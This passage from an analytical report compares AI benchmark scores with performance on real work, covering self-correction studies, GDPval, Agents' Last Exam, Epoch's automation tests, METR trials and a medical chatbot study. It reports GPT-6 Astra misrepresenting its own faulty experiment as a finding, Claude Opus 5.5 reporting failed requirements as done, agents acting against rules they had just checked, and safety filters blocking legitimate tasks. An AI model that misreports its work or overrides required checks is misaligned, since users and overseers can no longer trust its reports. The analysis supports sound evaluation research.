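|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |

Intrinsic revision raised the accuracy of all eleven models, but none repaired even a quarter of its wrong first answers. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the reasoning traces that noted a conflict between an answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. Some models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 60% of the better interpretations it found.

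The comparison between companies is much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3, so most of its reasoning was presumably hidden. The table also covers only puzzles with an identifiable first and final answer, which may not be typical. Doubao 2.1 Pro's final accuracy was 86% on these puzzles and 41% on the full set.

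These studies don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether the newest models have the same repair and damage rates. Evidence from work tasks suggests that models still don't reliably detect their own mistakes. In SWE-CoWork, nearly a third of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests. GPT-6 Astra has also misread the results of its own faulty experiment, as the next section describes.

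### How training produces correction

Ordinary training text contains few examples of people correcting themselves mid-sentence, because writers usually fix their mistakes before publishing. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in post-training datasets. The typical example in datasets for ordinary chat models contained none, while the medians for two datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write far more text, which accounts for some of the difference, and "but" doesn't always introduce a correction. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

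Researchers can also construct such examples. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes prompts that contain a question, some reasoning with a known wrong step, and a phrase such as "Wait, something seems off". The model has to continue from there, which gives it practice recovering from an error partway through.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to mark the errors. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose that in some attempts the model stops to check its work. Using a, r and d as before, those attempts will on average earn

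(1 − a) × r − a × d

more reward than the others. If this is positive, training will tend to make checking more common. So checking spreads under the same condition that makes revision worthwhile, although nobody has told the model to check anything. DeepSeek's researchers described something like this in January 2025. As they trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, its solutions grew longer and it began to go back over earlier steps.

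This works only if the reward is reliable. If the program accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces the mistaken "correction" that led to it. Even with an accurate reward, a model that gets two attempts and is rewarded for the final result can learn to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, rather than learn to correct mistakes.

Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with that problem in 2024 by adding a bonus during training for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. Before this training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Developers can therefore train intrinsic correction, at least for mathematics, and the failures Huang and colleagues found in 2023 weren't permanent features of language models.

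Practice at reflection may mainly improve models' first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped after either one or six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the six-answer solutions made the models 4.05 points more accurate, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Seeing several routes to the same answer may have taught the models more mathematics.

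### The value of knowing where the error is

Telling a model only that its solution is wrong can leave a huge number of possibilities. In a problem with 20 steps, two choices at each step and only one correct path, a model that guesses has a one in 1,048,576 chance of being right. It may need hundreds of thousands of attempts if a checker only rejects whole solutions. If the checker also identifies the first wrong step, the model can switch that step and keep everything before it, so it needs about ten corrections on average and at most 20.

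*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. When a model can reliably find its earliest error, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with the length of the problem. If it can find errors only in the second half of its solutions, it still has to guess the first half, and most of the advantage disappears. The theorem assumes that the model doesn't return to paths it has already rejected, but the paper found that real models sometimes do.

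Wolf and colleagues also worked out how much a model should adjust to feedback from an unreliable critic. In their simplified setting, the critic marks the first wrong step with probability p and otherwise marks the last correct one. Each mark should divide the odds of taking that step again by p / (1 − p). If the critic is right 80% of the time, one mark divides the odds by four and two marks divide them by 16, so the step becomes less likely but remains possible. They show that this rule is the best way to extend a sequence of attempts in an idealised form of reinforcement learning, though they didn't train a model to see whether it learns the rule.

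A proof checker gives especially good feedback because it rejects invalid steps and reports where they are. Program tests are often less informative because a failed test doesn't always show which function is faulty.

Reliable feedback also prevents damage, because the model can stop once its work passes. If a perfect checker protects right answers and the model repairs a share r of its remaining errors in each round, its accuracy after k rounds is

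1 − (1 − a) × (1 − r)ᵏ

A model that starts with 40% of its answers correct and repairs 30% of its remaining errors each round reaches 58% after one round, 71% after two and 79% after three. In practice, the repair rate usually falls because the easy errors are fixed first. An evaluator should also ask whether users could check answers the same way. A programmer can run tests at work, but someone who asks a medical question has no answer key.

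### What a test of revision has to record

A benchmark that grades only the final answer can't show whether the model revised it. A model that scores 70% may have got 70% right immediately, or it may have started at 50%, corrected 25 points' worth of errors and spoiled five points' worth of right answers. Comparing total accuracy before and after revision doesn't show how many answers the model corrected or spoiled. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216 because it corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. A test has to save the first and final answers to every question, including the questions the model got right the first time.

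A test of self-correction also has to record whether the grader could read each answer. A model may reach its length limit before stating its answer, and the grader then marks the missing answer wrong. If the model states the same conclusion on its second attempt, this looks like a correction. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer. For two large models, revision seemed to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but real changes of answer contributed nothing to the net gain in any of the five comparisons.

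This may also explain an odd result in Zhang's study, where revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%. Meta reported about 84% for this model in 2024. Something in the test must have lowered the accuracy of its first answers, perhaps a lack of room to reason, and the second pass may have partly corrected for it.

A fair test of self-correction should compare it with a fresh attempt that uses the same amount of computing power. It should also state exactly what feedback the model received and whether it came from an answer key. To measure how well a model detects errors, evaluators have to ask it about right answers as well as wrong ones and count the false alarms. To measure how well it locates them, evaluators need errors whose position is known. This usually means planting them, but Tsui found that planted errors can be much easier to catch than real ones.

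To test an agent, an evaluator can plant a fault in a randomly chosen half of a set of software projects and log which files the agent inspects, which tests it runs and what it changes. The projects without a planted fault show how often the agent makes unnecessary repairs to working code. Because the log records actions, the evaluator does not have to rely on the agent's visible reasoning, which may be only a short summary and can leave out corrections made silently.

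## How do the highest-scoring models perform at real work?

Researchers can tell from a log that an agent found a planted fault, but not whether anyone would use the software it repaired. For that, they need work that somebody wants and people who can judge it. They have tried simulated jobs, real assignments that experts grade, decisions by the people who would use the result, and measurements of time saved. The tests closest to real work tend to include few tasks or use old models, because expert judgement is slow and expensive.

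### Simulated workplaces

In a simulated company, a program can check every action an agent takes, and mistakes do no real harm. The best agents succeeded on about 70% of Wong's simulated workdays but only about 8% of Xuan's software assignments.

Much office work consists of following written rules that apply whatever else comes up. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) gave agents 65 routine tasks in areas such as finance, insurance and medical billing. Each task came with an expert-written procedure of 20 to 124 pages, and Chen changed the rules and thresholds for every task so that agents couldn't rely on rules they had seen before. Programs checked 824 criteria, about 13 per task, and a trial passed only if it met every criterion for its task. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading ones passed fewer than 25%. If the criteria were independent, a 36.2%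 pass rate would correspond to meeting each one about 92% of the time.

In some failures, agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, like a clerk who looks up the refund limit, sees that a claim exceeds it and pays anyway. Agents also let a plausible request from inside the company override the handbook. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain either failure, since the agents had the rule available and in some cases had just applied it.

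These tests mostly provide evidence about the shift gap, because they replace exam-like questions with office work but still have a program grade it. They can't measure the grading gap, since no employer receives the work. A simulation may also be harsher than a real office, where a colleague might stop a wrong refund before it went out.

### Real assignments, graded by experts

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks that experienced professionals created from their own work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one task, preparing a price quote from a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 matched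 or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

The Remote Labor Index gave a very different impression a month after GDPval's launch. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 finished freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and video games, which had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the top score to 3.75%.

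Those two scores amount to six and nine projects, so the improvement could easily be luck. They also come from models several generations older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they shouldn't be quoted as the current level.

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index results are largely compatible, because GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly end in documents or spreadsheets, and a model can win a comparison with work that a client would send back. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring D, the share of real tasks whose results people would accept, although evaluators judge the work in place of the client. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it can't show how well an agent handles unclear instructions. Neither test isolates any one of the three gaps, because nobody graded comparable benchmark questions in the same way.

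### A quarter, or three-fifths?

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has far more assignments: 1,490, gathered from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). They include preparing a legal filing and designing a part for manufacture, and would normally take a person hours to weeks. An agent gets credit for an assignment only if the finished product is correct and complete.

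The best system in the original results, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 26.2%. On the hardest assignments, the average pass rate across all systems was 2.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed none. Spending more didn't reliably help, and one configuration that used $630 of computing power passed only 2.9%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. If that figure is comparable with the earlier best of 26.2%, the top score more than doubled within months. But OpenAI didn't state which assignments it used or how it scored them, and it listed each model's best result across effort settings.

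The other scores in OpenAI's table give some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, already scores 53.6%. If the scores are comparable, GPT-5.6 gained 27 points over GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 added only six more. Progress can be that uneven, but a change in the tasks, harness or scoring would produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 also scores high, at 55.5%, which one might not expect if only OpenAI had trained for this test. Running GPT-5.5 again in the September setup would show how much of the rise came from the change in setup.

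Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra avoids most of this difficulty, because both scores come from the same table. It also gives some idea of whether other work improved as fast.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 |
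| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |

Between these two models, the score on Agents' Last Exam rose more slowly than most of the other scores OpenAI published. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and outsiders can't easily check its internal tests. There is no similar comparison of scores for the much larger rise from 26.2% to 53.6%.

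Agents' Last Exam measures success on real assignments under a strict grader. This is probably closer to D than what most benchmarks measure, but work can meet a written standard and still disappoint the person who needed it.

### Harder jobs and private code

Scores started much lower on a more recent test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026. Its 206 tasks are in fields where SemiAnalysis expects advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model that day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. With 206 tasks, the difference between those two scores could be due to chance.

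Part of the shortfall comes from safety filters rather than a lack of ability. The filters sometimes stop these models from working on GDPx's biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks, and a blocked task scores zero. Kan and colleagues think there are fair arguments both for counting those tasks and for leaving them out. That seems right, because users need a score that includes blocked tasks, while people estimating a model's underlying ability need one that excludes them.

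The builders also say they wanted a difficult benchmark, because an easy one soon stops showing differences between new models. A score of 19.3% therefore doesn't mean GPT-6.2 Astra can do a fifth of the work in these fields.

Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) addresses the exposure gap by using companies' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Its tasks include fixing a billing system and migrating customers. Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8%, whereas the best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Comparing these scores doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the benchmarks also test different kinds of work and SWE-bench Pro had many faulty tasks. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, each attempted eight times by eight configurations, for 640 attempts in total. Repeated attempts make each task's result steadier, but they don't make the ten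 tasks more representative. If a model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the 38.8% would have a margin of error of about ±30 points.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, starting in February 2026, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried AI systems on tasks he would otherwise have done himself. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result, and the systems failed every task. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that can act for its user, copied part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho thought there was a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole job, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

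In October, Epoch published a larger version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

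*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed about equally well. Their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, where 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

Work can earn marks and still be misleading, as in one research task where GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much those models could write) so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

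To see how much damage this can do, suppose that a model gets 80% of questions right when it has enough room. If the limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random, its score becomes

0.78 × 0.80 = 62%

Hard questions need longer answers, so in practice the cut-offs would mostly leave hard questions blank. A reader who saw only the finished write-up could easily mistake this for a limit on ability. The blank answers were a clue that something had gone wrong, and an experienced researcher would probably have checked the settings first. But people make this kind of mistake too, as the argument over output limits in the Tower of Hanoi experiments showed.

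Astra's experiment also fits the wider pattern in Epoch's results. The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

### What the models drew

In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and produced a graph so crowded that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a simple chart from the same assignment. Nobody had written down what to leave out, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

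In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reports a much better experience with the next version. He asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and in a single attempt it produced a video that he judged to be about as good as a human expert's. He calls the model "jagged", meaning that it is expert at many tasks but still well behind people at parts of others. He finds that its weak spots are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

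Mollick left the model free to choose something it could do well, while Epoch needed a particular chart in a particular style, which is closer to most paid work. This difference may matter more than the version number.

However, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in, Fable 5.1 would presumably have had one acceptable result instead of none. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also means that models could continue to produce no acceptable work on the test while Epoch automates more of its jobs.

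### How far eleven tasks go

Epoch's test is mainly evidence about the grading gap. The same work scores 65% if graded by adding up rubric items and zero if graded by whether Epoch would use it as submitted. This difference isn't a grading gap of 65 points, because the 65% isn't a success rate in the same sense as C, the expected score on real tasks. It also doesn't mean that the models did 65% of the work, because the rubric items they met may have been the easy ones.

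Eleven tasks are a small sample. A model with a 24% chance of producing acceptable work on each task, independently, would still fail all eleven about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05. So even if the tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, the result would be compatible with a model that does nearly a quarter of that work acceptably.

GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 of Epoch's tasks. If its 59.3% success rate on Agents' Last Exam applied to those tasks too, the chance of failing them all would be about one in 20,000. The two tests must therefore differ in difficulty or strictness, and neither result can be taken as the model's general success rate at work.

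Epoch is also only one employer. It chose the tasks and set the standard, and its staff do a kind of research that few offices do, so a law firm or a hospital might get better or worse results from the same models. Employers often revise a new employee's first draft, so a result of "rejected or revised" doesn't by itself distinguish a poor worker from an ordinary one. Giving several new employees one unaided attempt at each task would show how demanding the standard is.

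In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard for employees. The two newest had just taken the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 scored 174, up from a best score of 169 in October. Progress on benchmarks had therefore not been enough for any model to meet the employee standard, but the models' work may still have improved, since a model that went from meeting 65% of the items to meeting 95% would still fail.

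### Would the maintainers merge it?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), to merge, or add to a project. The four came from three of the projects in the benchmark.

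They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and would have merged only 68% of those. Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR used this figure to correct the agents' results:

corrected merge rate = share of AI changes accepted / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, for example, the corrected rate would be 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The 68% is based on 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points. That alone means the corrected rate in this example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

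After the correction, METR found that maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The merge rate was on average 24 points below the test score. This is one of the most direct measurements of a grading gap, because the problem and the code stayed the same and only the grader changed. The gap may differ on ordinary work, since METR measured it on benchmark items.

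The agents ran on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which are now old. They also couldn't revise their changes after a maintainer commented, as human contributors usually do. If they could, they would probably get more of their work accepted.

AI-written code that isn't ready to merge can still save time. In August 2025, METR published a smaller study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its changes was ready to merge. METR estimated that each change that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

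In research, the people who first worked on a question can judge results much as maintainers judge code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This resembles Epoch's finding that models are better at coding than at designing and interpreting experiments.

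Two questions are very little evidence about D. An agent that produced acceptable research 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in 20. The original authors know the subject better than anyone, but they may prefer their own approach, and other experts might have judged the work less harshly. The study shows that an agent can finish the engineering without producing a result that satisfies the original authors, but it can't show how often this happens.

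### Do people finish sooner?

Acceptance rates leave out the person working with the model. A developer can throw away a bad suggestion, so a tool that often fails may still help. Suppose a job takes T minutes by hand, that asking the model and checking its answer takes c minutes, and that the answer is usable with probability q. If the developer starts from scratch whenever it isn't, the expected time is

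c + (1 − q) × T

The model saves time on average only if asking it and checking its answer take less time than the chance of a usable answer multiplied by the time the job would take without the model. For a two-hour job and a 40% chance of a usable answer, asking and checking have to take less than 48 minutes.

METR measured AI's overall effect on developers' speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%).

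The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so checking and discarding them probably used up much of the time they saved. They also knew their projects far better than the model did. Larger field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another company had found that developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained more. The METR result is therefore not an estimate for programmers in general, even for 2025. Its more lasting lesson may be that people can badly misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

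METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. In the results published in February 2026, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, but the estimate for the returning group had moved from a clear slowdown in the first trial to a probable speed-up.

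The new figures probably understate the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of developers said that they had held back some jobs to avoid having to do them without AI. Suppose that AI saves 40% of the time on five of a developer's ten equally long jobs and nothing on the other five, so that the true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of the five jobs where AI helps, the average saving measured in the trial will be only 11%. METR concluded that it needed a different trial design.

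METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem by giving every participant an AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

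This is a good result for Fable 5, but it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. The pilot had only one task, which was a convenient choice because anyone can check a speed improvement by timing the program. The 1.8 figure also counts only the hours people spent working, so an employer who has to wait for the computer, or pay for it, might see a smaller benefit.

Trials of this kind don't measure any of the three gaps. The time people save also depends on how easily they can spot errors, so they could save time even if A − D is large, or lose time even if it is fairly small.

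### Patients with a chatbot

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark articles discussed at the start, also ran a trial with Rebecca Payne and colleagues, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever that person would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

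| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without one of these models | 47.0% | about the same as those with one |

The models were very good at naming conditions when they were given the whole description, but people who used them did worse at this than people who didn't. The conversations suggest two reasons. Participants often left out important symptoms, and the models named a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even when a model did name one, many participants didn't include it in their final answer, perhaps because the model had also suggested wrong ones. Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar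 terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Of the three gaps, this is mostly a shift gap. The medical cases and the answer key stayed the same, but the model had to get its information from a person and rely on that person to use its reply. Scores fell by at least 60 points for naming conditions but by only about 12 for choosing the level of care, partly because the models weren't very good at that even when working alone.

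The trial can't show how people would do with today's models, which may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult. Simulated clients and colleagues in tests of office work could have the same fault if they explain what they want more clearly than a busy person would.

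## What explains the gap, and what evidence would tell the explanations apart?

In the medical trial, people often left out symptoms that the model needed, so missing information explains some of the fall in scores. The cause is less clear for most other work. There are at least five explanations for why models with high benchmark scores disappoint in practice, and several could be true at once: models recall test items, developers train them too narrowly, models lack context and can't learn on the job, benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. An opposing view is that scores reflect a real shared ability or even understate what models can do.

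### Recalled test items

Qin, Xie and colleagues got base models to write out real test questions, which is some of the best evidence that models recall test items. Comparing performance on public and private tasks is another way to look for recall. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has extended OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional work with held-out tasks.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points |
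|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 goes from last of these five to first, as one would expect if the public tasks had helped the other models more. But Mercor's tasks may just be harder. The public set has 220 tasks, and if Mercor's has about as many, the 9.4-point difference between Fable 5's drop and Opus 5's has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so it could be due to chance. Mercor also has a commercial interest here, because it sells AI developers the expertise they would need to write new tasks.

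Memorisation doesn't easily explain why models do badly at real work after doing well on test items they can't have memorised. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra was nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3's private games, but none of its work for Epoch AI was good enough to use as submitted. Memorised answers may inflate many public scores, but something else must explain the gap between its results on those games and its work for Epoch.

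### Training that is too narrow

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder blamed narrow training for the gap. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

Sutskever thinks the gap comes partly from how developers choose training tasks. In pre-training they use nearly all the text they can get, so they have little to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build, and he thinks they often take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on at launch, perhaps without meaning to. He also thinks models generalise much worse than people, so the skills they gain on these tasks don't transfer well to others.

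Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, both expect the second student to have the better career. I'm inclined to agree, but the second student is probably unusually talented, so a better career wouldn't show that the first student's extra practice did any harm.

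Sutskever's explanation requires both that training is narrow and that models generalise poorly, since narrow training would matter little if models generalised well. Evidence since 2025 counts against the second claim, at least in mathematics and in games with unfamiliar rules. He could reply that models still generalise poorly to work that can't be checked exactly. To test that, someone would have to state in advance which other tasks a skill should carry over to, because otherwise any failure can count as poor generalisation.

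### Missing context and no learning on the job

Patel (2025) puts more weight on what models fail to learn after training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel replies that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that building a training process for every small task in every lab wouldn't be worthwhile. Patel argues that people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few corrections.

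This argument contains two claims. A model may lack context that a longer prompt could supply, such as which of a firm's clients always sends invoices late. It may also fail to improve with practice, so that its fiftieth report for the same employer is no better than its first. Adding background to the prompt tests only the first claim.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor of performance on well-defined tasks. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to work without AI on simplified versions of tasks from its own accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. On the four tasks shown, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

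These results fit the idea that models do well once they have all the information they need, but the study didn't remove that information to see whether scores fell. It would also be odd if licensed accountants did only 37% of their normal work correctly, so the tasks or the marking may have been unlike what they are used to.

Experiments that vary how much information models get have mixed results. Complete requirements helped GPT-5.6 Luna finish far more of the Upwork tasks, but didn't help GPT-6 Astra complete more SWE-CoWork assignments. The second result is the main objection to the idea that missing context explains the whole gap.

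In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. But he expects superintelligence by 2030, so he evidently doesn't see the problem as permanent.

### Benchmarks that favour checkable tasks

A benchmark has to be graded, so its builders may choose tasks a program can check and leave out tasks that take judgement. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason benchmark progress has been faster than AI's economic effects. They add that builders often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do. A score can then rise quickly without showing how close a model is to performing like a competent professional.

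*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It uses a language model to match the tasks to O\*NET, a government database of occupations and the work they involve. People checked a sample of 90 matches and mostly agreed with them.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues class 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. They attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", since benchmark builders prefer fields with clear instructions and easily verified results.

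Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts match it. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and reach 208 of 923 occupations. Lawyers' tasks have heavy coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

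The occupation count is generous because it includes any occupation with at least one covered task. But coverage is lower because Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved, limited the number of benchmarks per job family, and considered only tasks for agents. Much of the uncovered time is also spent on physical work, which language models aren't expected to do.

Mercor included its own benchmarks in the map, and it would profit if developers paid for more benchmarks. The study by Wang and colleagues is a useful check because it comes from universities and reaches a similar conclusion, but it isn't fully independent support because Mercor borrowed the study's method of matching tasks to occupations.

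Neither map shows that models are bad at the missing work. Models could be excellent at court clerks' tasks, for example, even if nobody has tested them. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, accepts that models are worse at tasks that are hard to check, but argues that they are only a couple of years behind on these tasks and improving quickly. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. His argument is a good reason not to assume that models can't learn to do hard-to-check work. But any benchmark of such work needs some way to mark the answers, so it may leave out the parts that are hardest to judge.

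### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's economic effects depend on how fast organisations can adapt to it, which may take decades. For example, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric power.

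Patel calls this explanation "cope". He points out that skilled immigrants fit into companies quickly, and that an AI could read all of a company's messages within minutes of starting. He argues that if models were as capable as human workers, companies would find them easier to take on than people. The argument has some merit, but a new employee enters an existing job, with established rules about who is responsible for mistakes. A company that gives the same job to an agent may have to work out those rules itself.

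A more serious objection is that slow adoption can't explain failures on work the models have attempted. Epoch AI wanted to use the models' work but rejected it. Slow adoption may explain why acceptable AI work has had little economic effect so far, but that gap is different from A − D, the difference between a benchmark score and the share of real tasks done acceptably.

### Scores that rise and fall together

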